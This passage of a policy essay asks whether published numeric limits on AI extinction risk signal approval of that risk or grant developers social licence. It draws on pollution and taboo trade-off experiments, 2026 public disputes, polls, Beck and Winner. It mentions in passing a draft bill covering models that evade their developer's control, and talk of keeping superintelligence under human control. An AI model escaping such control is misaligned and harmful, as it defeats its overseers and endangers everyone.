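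Researchers can test whether permits remove stigma. In *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?*, Hajin Kim (2023) points out that critics usually compare permits with a total ban, which is unfair because ordinary legal limits also allow some pollution. An earlier Israeli experiment found less outrage at pollution under a tax, but its participants compared a company that had paid the tax with companies that had broken the law.

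Kim asked more than 2,300 Americans to read about malzene, an invented pollutant that causes asthma and chest pain. Some read that the government had limited each company's emissions, some that it had introduced a tax or tradable permits, and some that it had done nothing. They rated how morally bad malzene pollution was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 62.9 with a limit, 67.2 with a tax and 64.0 with permits, so letting companies pay to pollute had not made pollution seem less wrong.

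Participants also judged a company that emitted ten tons of malzene and obeyed the rules. With a plain limit, 44% considered it a morally bad actor, compared with 58% under the tax and 65% under permits. Kim had predicted this, reasoning that a limit draws a clear line between approved and forbidden pollution, while a tax charges for every ton. In a later version of the paper, Kim (2024) suggests that pricing pollution may reduce the reputational benefit of obeying the law.

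Of the rules Kim tested, a plain limit is the most relevant to the endorsement claim because it most resembles a numeric tolerance. Participants were less likely to condemn a company that had stayed within a limit than one that had complied with either kind of price, but 44% still condemned it. Kim didn't ask this question of people who had read that there was no regulation, because the company had no rule to obey. The experiment therefore can't show whether a limit makes a polluter look better than having no limit at all.

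### Three ways to state one in a million

The second premise treats every published tolerance as the same kind of statement. But a figure of one in a million can appear in quite different sentences:

- "One in a million is acceptable."
- "Nobody may exceed one in a million."
- "We will stop above one in a million."

"All right" is also ambiguous. Heutel and Kelleher explain that Goodin criticised economists for treating an "optimal" amount of environmental damage as "not merely all right, but actually right". Someone can think pollution is permissible, given the hard choices a society faces, and still deny that it is ever right. The claim that stating an acceptable risk endorses it sounds most damning when "all right" is taken to mean "right".

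The statement "One in a million is acceptable" comes closest to expressing approval, because it is a judgement of the risk itself. A speaker who added "but nobody should accept it" would be contradicting himself. The speaker may still mean only that the risk is permissible, and some regulators prefer the word "tolerable" to make that clear.

"Nobody may exceed one in a million" prohibits larger risks without stating that smaller ones are allowed. Listeners will usually assume that they are, just as people who read "no more than eight passengers" in a lift assume that eight may ride. Philosophers of language call this an implicature. Unlike the literal content of a sentence, a speaker can cancel it without contradiction. A regulator could say that nobody may exceed one in a million and that everybody below it must keep reducing the risk. The prohibition therefore doesn't itself express approval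 of smaller risks, though listeners may well infer approval if the regulator says nothing more.

Whether a limit on extinction risk expresses approval also depends on the rule it replaces. If a country replaced a ban on the most advanced AI systems with a limit of one in a million, it would give companies a permission they had lacked. AI developers face no such limit now, so introducing one would forbid larger risks without permitting anything new.

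"We will stop above one in a million" is a promise about the speaker's own conduct. It does not strictly commit the speaker to anything at lower levels of risk, but a company that makes the promise while building more powerful systems shows that it will carry on below the limit. Anderson and Pildes hold that every action expresses an intention, so they would have to say that the company expresses a willingness to run the risk. Willingness is weaker than approval, because people often go ahead with things they regret having to do. The public is still entitled to judge the company's willingness, which means asking what its reasons are.

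### Who is speaking

The same sentence can therefore express different attitudes when different people say it. A developer that profits from AI resembles the person deciding whether to visit the hospital. If it runs a one-in-a-million risk of extinction because it expects AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions, it may be showing concern for people, even if it has misjudged the odds. If it runs the risk to earn more money or beat a competitor, it is treating its own advantage as a good enough reason to endanger everyone. A developer will usually have both kinds of reason and mention only the flattering ones. Under a public standard, observers can ask how much the developer spends on reducing the risk further once it is below the limit, and whether it would keep the limit if a rival pulled ahead.

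A regulator that sets a limit is mainly restraining other people, but it can't claim to have no opinion about the risk it still allows, because it could have chosen a stricter figure. A limit can also signal disapproval of the hazard. In exploratory analyses, Kim found that participants who read about a plain limit on malzene were more inclined to think the government considered the pollution immoral than those who read about prices. Participants who got that impression also tended to judge the pollution more harshly, particularly if they trusted the government. A limit can send this signal while also protecting the reputation of companies that stay within it, and the endorsement claim covers only the second effect.

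Russell is a critic and has no power to permit the risk. He uses the nuclear limit as a demand on developers. If a developer later quoted his figure to defend its own risk, the developer would be the one approving it.

### Speed limits, medicines and aircraft

Societies set limits on many deadly activities without seeming to approve of the deaths that still occur. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 70 miles an hour knows that some people will die in cars travelling at 65, but hardly anyone would accuse it of endorsing those deaths. The comparison with a numeric tolerance is limited, though, because a speed limit contains no probability of death, which makes it more like a capability threshold. If a road sign announced that the authorities would allow up to 30 deaths a year on the next stretch, many drivers would find it grotesque, even if the actual policy hadn't changed. Psychologists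 call such exchanges of something sacred for something ordinary "taboo trade-offs", and people often respond to them with outrage. Kelman would say the reactions differ because the speed limit leaves the deaths implicit, while the sign turns them into a rule.

Drug approval is a closer comparison. Medicines regulators review estimates of how many patients a drug will harm, and they sometimes approve a drug they expect to kill a few. They approve the drug because it will do patients more good than harm. Anderson and Pildes argue that people show concern for others largely by pursuing consequences that are good for them, so a regulator can approve a dangerous drug out of concern for the sick. But a chance of death that is reasonable in a cancer drug would be outrageous in a headache pill. Drug regulators can judge a risk worth running for a particular benefit without declaring any probability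 of death acceptable in general, whereas a bare limit on extinction risk specifies no benefit.

The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is the best counterexample, because it is a genuine numeric tolerance and it would be a misunderstanding to read it as approval of plane crashes. So the second premise is false as a general claim about numeric tolerances, and its supporters need to explain why extinction is different.

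One possible reason to judge a limit on extinction risk differently from other safety limits is that nobody would be left to respond to an extinction. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, courts award compensation and regulators may tighten the rules. These responses show that the deaths count as a failure even when the crash rate stays within the limit. With extinction, people can show concern for the victims only beforehand, in the reasons they give for the limit and in their efforts to stay well below it.

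Extinction also leaves no survivors who gained from the gamble, whereas a regulator whose approved drug kills one patient can point to others it saved. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is a partial answer, since the people who face the risk are also the ones who might live much longer. A developer could therefore accept some risk out of concern for people, but only if longer lives are its actual reason for accepting it.

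### A limit or an allowance

The third premise still needs narrowing, because an attitude towards a risk of death is different from an attitude towards the death itself. A mother who drives her child to school accepts a small chance that the child will die in a crash, but she doesn't think the death would be all right. Her attitude shows in how she treats the risk that remains. Observers would start to doubt her concern if she left the child's seat belt unfastened because she thought the roads were already safe enough.

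The size of the risk matters too. It is difficult to see contempt for humanity in someone who has a decent reason for running a risk as small as Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵ per year. But a risk of one in a million per year means thousands of expected deaths a year, and someone who considers that acceptable without offering a very good reason does seem to care too little about the people who might die.

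The endorsement claim is therefore true of some published tolerances. A numeric tolerance expresses approval when its author calls the risk below it acceptable, or treats that risk as an allowance that can be used up without further justification or effort to reduce it. Expressing that approval is wrong when the risk is large relative to its possible benefits, or when the author takes it mainly for private gain. A developer comes close to expressing this wrongful approval, whatever its stated intentions, if it picks its own limit, profits from the risk and describes the room beneath the limit as a "budget" to "spend". A regulator does not express it by imposing the same figure on companies that previously had no limit and requiring them to keep reducing the risk below it.

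## How does the public react when a number is attached to AI deaths?

Anyone who objects to publishing a limit is predicting how the public will interpret it. Readers may take a cap on a risk as approval of that risk, even if the regulator expresses none. Hardly anyone has published a numeric tolerance for deaths from AI, so the closest evidence comes from psychologists' experiments on lives and money, and from two public disputes in autumn 2026 over other kinds of numbers.

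### Weighing a child's life against a million dollars

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people react to taboo trade-offs, such as weighing a life against money. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important, and so thinks it wrong even to compare it with something ordinary. They predicted that observers would be angry with a person who made the comparison, and angrier the longer that person spent on it, even if the final choice was the right one.

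For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and purchases that American law forbade, such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden ones. Libertarians expressed little outrage at either kind.

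In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a director at a major hospital. In half the versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who needed one to live, or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the other half, only one liver was available, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. The versions also differed in whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and in which option he chose.

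When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and spending the money on the hospital, readers' outrage averaged 5.41 if he chose the hospital and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. Readers were more outraged when he took a long time to decide. If he saved Johnny, outrage averaged 1.51 when he decided quickly and 3.43 when he agonised first. Even 3.43 is below the midpoint of the scale, so readers thought less of him without really condemning him. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital.

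When Robert had to choose between two children, thinking for longer reduced outrage instead of increasing it. Outrage averaged 3.18 if he took his time and 4.37 if he decided quickly, apparently because readers wanted him to find the choice hard.

Publishing a numeric tolerance reveals that the publisher has thought about how much risk to other people's lives to allow. Based on these results, the public's reaction will probably depend on what it thinks the publisher weighed against those lives. A developer that appears to weigh extinction against revenue is like Robert with his million dollars. A regulator that weighs the risk against diseases AI might cure is closer to Robert with one liver and two children, and people may respect it for deliberating. Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient considering surgery also presents the choice as lives against lives.

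Participants in the experiment also rated how willing they were to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donations. Those who had read about Johnny and the money averaged 4.88, compared with 4.06 for those who had read about the two boys. Among them, those who read that Robert had spent a long time weighing Johnny against the money averaged 5.33. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people felt tainted by the comparison and wanted to reaffirm their values, but admit that the story may simply have made the need for organs seem more urgent. On either explanation, reading about the trade-off seems to have made people more willing to act against the harm, at least by their own account.

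The comparison with an extinction limit is loose. Johnny's story is about one named child who needs a million-dollar transplant, and it includes no probability. A limit of one in a million concerns everybody and will probably never be tested. People may be less angry about a small chance of death than about a hospital that lets a particular boy die.

### A researcher says "over 10%"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next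 decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger's figure amounts to at least 820 million expected deaths. Spread evenly over ten years, it gives each person roughly a 1% chance of dying from this cause each year, about 10,000 times the individual risk that many regulators allow. Hubinger was estimating the risk, and he did not name a level that he or his employer would accept.

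Similar estimates had been public for years. As Axios points out, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". None had caused a similar uproar. But Hubinger was a safety lead at a major developer, and he gave his estimate after a colleague's resignation and while admitting that there was no plan, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reaction was to the number itself.

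Outsiders judged Hubinger's estimate by the limits on risk they knew from other parts of life. Axios explained that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

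An estimate can also make a developer appear willing to tolerate a certain level of risk. If a company's own safety lead thinks the risk is above 10%, and the company keeps building, an observer may conclude that it finds a 10% risk acceptable. Coxon's word "gambling" invites that conclusion. That conclusion would be unfair to Hubinger, who may work there to reduce the risk, but it is harder to dismiss as a criticism of the company.

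Some critics wanted researchers to stop giving such numbers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, posted on 14 September, the software developer Jake Gold (2026) argued that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. He wrote that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He contrasted this with COVID, where epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks. He wanted researchers to keep explaining how things could go wrong, but without giving a percentage. He also recommended a response by another technologist, Bryan Cantrill, who thought it irresponsible to spread such fear.

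Gold is right that the figures are subjective. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives one is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which also reports estimates as high as 99.99%. But Gold thinks the figures frighten people more than the evidence justifies, which is nearly the reverse of the claim that numbers legitimise the risk. Both could be correct, since the same people might be alarmed by an estimate of 10% and reassured by a limit of one in a million.

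The immediate political reaction was alarm. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Ashley Gold reported in Semafor that the warnings had "jolted awake" some members of Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Amodei published a long essay urging leading American developers to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

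The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he long avoided thinking about the subject because he feared what he would feel obliged to do. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He eventually joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

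### Polls before and after

Pollsters had been asking Americans about extinction long before September. YouGov asked a very large sample in 2023, and MarketingProfs reports a later YouGov survey with the same wording. SmarterArticles describes a poll that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll that the magazine The Argument ran in early summer 2026. Two more polls appeared after Coxon's resignation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers one by Politico, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the other.

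| Date | Source | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | MarketingProfs | 1,110 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| Oct 2025 | SmarterArticles | 1,770 adults | AI likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | 3,008 voters | Humanity likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
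| Sept 2026 | Landymore | Over 2,000 adults | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The pollsters asked different questions, so the rise from 27% in June to 73% in September does not show that Hubinger's number frightened the public. The share had been 53% in October 2025, and fear of AI surely did not halve by June and then nearly triple by September. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, and "at least a moderate chance" is easier to agree with than "likely".

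Polls that repeat the same question suggest slower change. YouGov had already found concern about extinction rising after March 2025, well before the row. Between 2023 and 2026 the increase was among liberals, whose concern rose from 42% to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026, so three years of alarming estimates from prominent people had apparently not changed their level of concern. Quinnipiac repeated a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and found little change between March and late September.

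Polls taken after the resignation show what people wanted done about AI. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright, including 58% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% of Trump voters. When Quinnipiac offered several options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they delayed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

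These answers suggest that the public has not accepted a 10% chance of extinction. But without answers to the same questions from August, they can't show that the number made anyone stricter. In Politico's poll, 26% said AI leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at the time, and Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

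Jain's poll best supports the idea that people can come to live with such a risk. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Jain writes in the title that these voters "don't care", which is too harsh, because people can worry about AI and still put rent and health care first. The poll also predates the uproar over Hubinger's figure, so the uproar can't explain their apparent calm.

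### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The other row began on 16 October 2026, when Politico published details of a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and was showing to members of Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had called in June for a law that would let the government block or delay AI deployments that pose catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could do so only if it found a foreseeable, imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

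The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

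Many journalists treated the 50-death threshold in Anthropic's proposed AI bill as a quota. TechSpot's report remarked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently "isn't really a problem". Three other articles put the same reading in their headlines: Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), Wilkins's *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the proposal of letting companies "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life".

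Other outlets treated the figure differently. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, described it fairly accurately as a definition. A Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), left the number out of its headline. KFBK News Radio, a Californian station, seems to have thought the limit was tough, judging by its title, *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026).

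The figure of 50 deaths defines the harm and does not set an acceptable level of risk. In the passage that Novara Media quotes, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the draft gives no percentage for "material". The journalists who wrote about permitted deaths were therefore wrong if they meant that Anthropic had stated how much risk it would accept.

They still had a point, because the draft used the definition to restrict what the government could do. A model about to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold for a blocking order, and the draft would keep other federal agencies from suspending it under the same framework. The draft would not permit those deaths, since a developer could still face lawsuits, and Tech Times UK warned readers not to assume that the government would have no other legal way to respond. TechSpot's joke about 49 people works like the lift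 sign, since readers assume that a rule allows whatever it doesn't forbid.

Dividing the draft's $1 billion by its 50 people also gives an unflattering figure of $20 million per person. The draft doesn't propose that exchange, since either harm alone would be enough, but it does treat lives and money as measures of the same thing. Tetlock and colleagues would expect that to cause offence, and the phrase "monetise human life" suggests that it did.

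Specialists objected to the bill's other conditions as well as the number. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the requirements for intervention an "absurdly high bar". Novara Media connects his remark with the rules that a threat must be imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He thought the bill would make people less safe than no bill at all. For extinction, the word "imminent" matters far more than the 50-person threshold. A model with a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years easily passes that threshold, but a judge could decide that the danger is too distant to be imminent. Headline writers mostly focused on the number, perhaps because 50 deaths are easy to picture.

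Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on X that the thresholds came "directly from existing standards in California law". He said the thresholds would not release companies from liability or stop the government from using its other powers. But he conceded that it might be "time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible. The protest had put pressure on Anthropic to make the rule stricter.

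### The same figures in a state law and a company framework

The Californian law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and penalises them if they break the commitments in those frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the law and wrote that its requirements would formalise what Anthropic and other companies already did. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopted nearly the same figures to comply, though it counts deaths but not serious injuries.

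The number serves a different purpose in each document. In SB 53, it determines which dangers a developer must plan for, so a lower number would give the developer more to do. In OpenAI's framework, it determines which risks are covered. In the draft bill, it restricts the government, so a higher number would leave developers freer. Cimino was right about where the figures came from, but his defence is weaker than it sounds, because copying a number from a planning duty into a limit on government power changes its effect. People could reasonably accept 50 in California and object to it in Washington.

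This also makes the three documents a useful test of what people object to. If they object to the figure itself, SB 53 and OpenAI's framework should have caused as much anger as the draft. If they object to a company limiting the government's power to stop it, only the draft should have caused anger.

OpenAI's framework is closer to a statement of approval in another respect. OpenAI says in it that it will deploy a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and promises a written justification each time. The company therefore already uses "acceptable", the word that critics of numeric tolerances find most objectionable, without attaching a probability to it.

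### Can people be angry and still accept the risk?

The October controversy supports part of the endorsement claim. Journalists and campaigners took a number as permission even though it did not state an acceptable probability. They would very likely take a published acceptable probability the same way, whatever its author intended, so a developer that publishes one should expect to be accused of condoning the risk.

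The same anger is evidence against the idea that publishing a number leads people to accept a risk. After Hubinger's estimate, members of Congress took more interest in regulation, and after the draft bill leaked, Anthropic offered to reconsider its thresholds. If people accepted a risk because they read a number as approval of it, the headlines about 50 deaths should have been much calmer. People seem more inclined to object when they think someone else has approved of their deaths.

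However, headlines are a poor measure of public opinion. Readers who found the 50-person threshold reassuring had little reason to post about it, and editors know that a death count attracts readers. The draft was also secret until Politico obtained it, and it came from a company many Americans already distrusted. If an elected regulator had published the same threshold after a public consultation, it might have drawn much less anger, or much less attention.

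Outrage may also fade. In both episodes people reacted within days to something new to them, whereas social licence can build up over years as a hazard becomes familiar. Someone who was furious in October about a figure of 50 deaths might be indifferent to it once it had been law for a decade.

The two numbers also differ from the ones that advocates of numeric tolerances have in mind. Ten per cent is a frightening probability and 50 deaths are easy to imagine, but one in a million sounds like almost nothing, so a limit at that level on the yearly chance of extinction might not draw much protest. That limit is equivalent to 8,200 expected deaths a year, more than 160 times the figure in Anthropic's draft, and the public would probably react very differently if a newspaper printed it that way.

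## Does a published limit give developers social licence to proceed?

The licence claim is about how people treat developers once any initial anger at a published limit has faded.

### What social licence is

Companies need legal permission for what they do, but they also depend on informal acceptance from the people around them, which is called social licence. A mine with every permit can still lose months of work if villagers block the road to it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, defines social licence as the extent to which local communities and other affected people approve of a project or organisation.

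Many people credit the phrase "social licence" to Jim Cooney of the mining company Placer Dome. *The social license to operate* (2019) recounts that he used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997 to distinguish public consent from a legal licence. Vanclay found earlier uses. In August 1996 the head of National Australia Bank said that Australian banks had only a weak hold on their social licence. That December the deputy chairman of BHP, another mining company, said that every company had to gain a "social licence", and admitted that BHP had not listened carefully enough to people along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea. Vanclay also found that social scientists had once used the phrase for the permission that some people, such as drunks and clowns, have to misbehave.

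The modern phrase began with executives who worried about losing public consent. Cooney notes in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* that opponents of mining now insist on social licence too. When MacMillan Bloedel, a Canadian forestry company, set out to improve its social licence, its managers could not find a definition, so they defined it as "meeting social expectations beyond the law". A legal limit can't be a social licence by that definition, because it is part of the law. Meeting the limit would give a developer social licence only if people came to feel that the developer had also met their expectations.

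### Beck on permitted poison

In *Risk Society*, the sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992) explains how that step might happen, using a German decree that set maximum amounts of pesticide in food and tobacco. A rule against poisoning people needs no number, and officials who write down how much poison food may contain have agreed to that much. "Whoever limits pollution has also concurred in it," Beck writes. A food producer that stays within the limit has officially poisoned nobody, however much toxin its products contain. Demanding food without any poison begins to sound utopian, and the permitted dose becomes normal.

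Beck thinks the permitted levels are mostly guesswork. He cites tests of the dioxin TCDD in which guinea pigs were three to five thousand times more sensitive than hamsters, and he questions how anyone could derive a safe human dose from such results. The decree also dealt with substances one at a time, although people swallow many at once. Beck compares this to a gang of poisoners asking a judge to acquit them because each gave the victim less than the limit. Companies could freely sell anything the decree did not list. People who fell ill had to prove which chemical had harmed them, and experts answered their complaints by pointing out that producers had kept to the permitted levels.

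Some of this applies to extinction almost unchanged. Ten developers that each run a one-in-a-million risk resemble the gang, and a limit on extinction alone would not cover a disaster that killed nine people in ten. But when Beck describes companies defending themselves with limits, he assumes that victims survive to complain. Nobody could bring a claim after an extinction, so a developer would need its defence beforehand, against people who object to a harm that hasn't happened.

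Beck compares permitted levels of pollution with a rule against poisoning anybody, though he concedes that they may "prevent the very worst". Factories were polluting before anyone set a level, and AI developers are already building powerful systems without any limit on extinction risk, so a supporter of published limits can fairly ask what licence a limit would add. Beck would presumably answer that it adds official consent. Once a government sets a limit, a developer can tell critics that somebody has agreed to the risk.

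He doesn't think such consent is permanent. Once the public accepts that a hazard is real, he writes, "acceptable exposures" can turn into "intolerable sources of hazards", and companies that once had public goodwill face the kind of questions prosecutors ask poisoners.

### Winner on hazards and risks

Critics may weaken their position even earlier, when they agree to call a danger a "risk". The political theorist Langdon Winner argues this in "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", an essay in *The Whale and the Reactor*. The title refers to a folk tale in which a rabbit punches a figure made of tar and gets more stuck with every blow.

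If people call a deep, open pit beside a school path a hazard, they will tell whoever is responsible to fill it or fence it, but if they call it a risk, they start to ask how likely a child is to fall in, how bad the injuries would be and whether a fence is worth the money. Winner points out that people usually speak of taking a risk when they hope to gain something, as investors and gamblers do. Anyone who adopts the word tacitly accepts that the dangerous practice has benefits and that the people it endangers will share them. He compares environmentalists who join a debate about risk to a newcomer in Las Vegas joining a poker game with the cards stacked against him.

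In Winner's view, the debate was biased against anyone who wanted a change. Industry had used chemicals carelessly for decades and people were accustomed to it, so those who objected had to supply the proof. At Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, a geneticist found signs that the waste might have damaged residents' chromosomes, but warned that the results should be interpreted cautiously because he had no comparison group. Winner contrasts the scrupulous care the geneticist had to take as a scientist with the apparent recklessness of the dumping.

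Winner makes an exception for the first experiments that recombined DNA from different organisms. He accepts "risk" as the right word there because nobody knew how likely an accident was or what it would do. Extinction from AI is more like those experiments than like a known hazard, since it hasn't happened and experts disagree about whether the danger exists. But Winner also worried that officials who thought of genetic engineering only as a problem of escaped microbes might approve anything that nobody could prove to carry a substantial, quantifiable risk. They might never ask whether humans should direct their own evolution. A limit on extinction risk could similarly distract people from asking whether a few companies should build superintelligence at all, even if it is safe.

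Winner's claim about the word itself is less convincing. Gambling sounds brave when people stake their own money, but criminal when they stake somebody else's life. Coxon and Russell both described AI development as a gamble with other people's lives, and neither conceded anything by doing so.

### From whether to build to whether the number is met

Beck and Winner between them suggest three ways in which a published tolerance could help a developer. The debate might shift from whether the developer should build a system to whether the system meets the tolerance. The developer might defend itself publicly by citing its compliance. And opponents might have to prove that the risk is too high.

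AI companies have been partly testing the first idea since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other developers followed with similar frameworks, which allow them to build more capable models as long as they add the promised safeguards. The name "responsible scaling" implies that scaling is settled and the only open question is how to do it. Freese (2026), in *The Threshold Problem*, objects that thresholds make a political choice look like an engineering one, when the person who decides how much to endanger others "may have billions invested in continuing".

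The frameworks that Freese criticises mostly state no probability of harm. If a capability threshold already lets a company present itself as responsible, a numeric tolerance may not add much social licence. Publishing the frameworks may have reduced demand for a halt, but it hasn't ended the argument about whether to build. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and nearly half of the respondents in Politico's poll thought a pause was justified.

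The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and there is "strong public buy-in", which amounts to social licence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how a prohibition might work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and think licensing and regulation would fail because nobody, regulators included, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and it would restrict research that could make smaller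 runs more powerful.

This plan also sets permitted levels, like those Beck describes. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and that models trained right at their limit will become more capable as methods improve. Any treaty short of a ban on all AI training would accept some of that danger. They would end the halt once developers could proceed safely, so they do not require the risk of extinction to fall to zero, but they name no probability that would count as safe. They reject managing the risk while development continues and nobody knows how to control the result.

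They haven't followed Winner's advice to avoid talk of risk. Like Russell, they compare the risk with those that other industries accept, and they treat those industries' limits as a reason to stop. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than 10%.

Someone who wants development halted might still oppose a limit too strict for any developer to meet, for fear that legislators would think they had dealt with the problem by passing it. Beck calls permitted levels "a sort of symbolic tranquilizer pill". Researchers have studied whether official limits do reassure people, both among those who live near factories and among homeowners.

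### Do people feel safe below an official limit?

Johnson and Chess (2003), in *How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?*, surveyed people who lived within a mile of industrial sites in New Jersey. They concluded that perhaps half were reassured when pollution was below a legal limit or health standard. Roughly as many doubted that the government would set such limits properly. Whether people were reassured seemed to depend more on trust than on knowledge. People who already had a poor view of industry or government, the ones officials would most like to reassure, tended to be unconvinced.

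The residents also read scenarios about an industrial chemical in their drinking water. The chemical's level was just above or just below the standard before treatment, and either just below the standard or half of it afterwards. Residents expressed great concern in every version, and their concern did not differ significantly between versions, even when treatment left a wider margin of safety. Because the treated water always met the standard, the experiment can't show whether people would have worried more without a standard.

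In *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*, Johnson (2003) tested the effect of calling a risk "acceptable", the word that critics of numeric tolerances like least. Volunteers read comparisons that a factory manager might use to explain the plant's risks, including a comparison with an official standard. For some readers, the manager added, "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." This sentence did not make people rate the comparisons worse, and it increased their trust in the manager. Readers who never saw it were just as likely to think the manager wanted them to accept the risk. After reading the comparisons, people judged the factory's benefits to be greater, but they did not judge its risks to be significantly smaller. If people reacted the same way to AI, a developer could gain social licence without making people feel safer.

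Comparing a risk with everyday ones can also work as a defence. In a mock lawsuit over asbestos in a school, volunteer jurors thought the installer less guilty after reading how the danger compared with risks such as eating peanut butter. Criticism from an expert witness undid the effect, unless the defence's own expert had answered it in advance. Johnson found that all these shifts were small compared with the influence of people's existing beliefs about risk. Compliance with a government limit might be a better defence than such comparisons, though. Most of Kim's participants who read about a plain pollution limit did not condemn a company that obeyed it.

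Some of the clearest evidence that limits can reassure people comes from research by Weinstein, Sandman and colleagues on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998) reports an experiment with 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina. Each read an invented news story about radiation in homes, then a test result for an imaginary home of their own. Some received only the result and its associated cancer risk. Others also received a chart with an arrow marking their home's position on a ladder of radiation levels. The chart showed the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency recommends action and compared the danger with background radiation and common causes of death.

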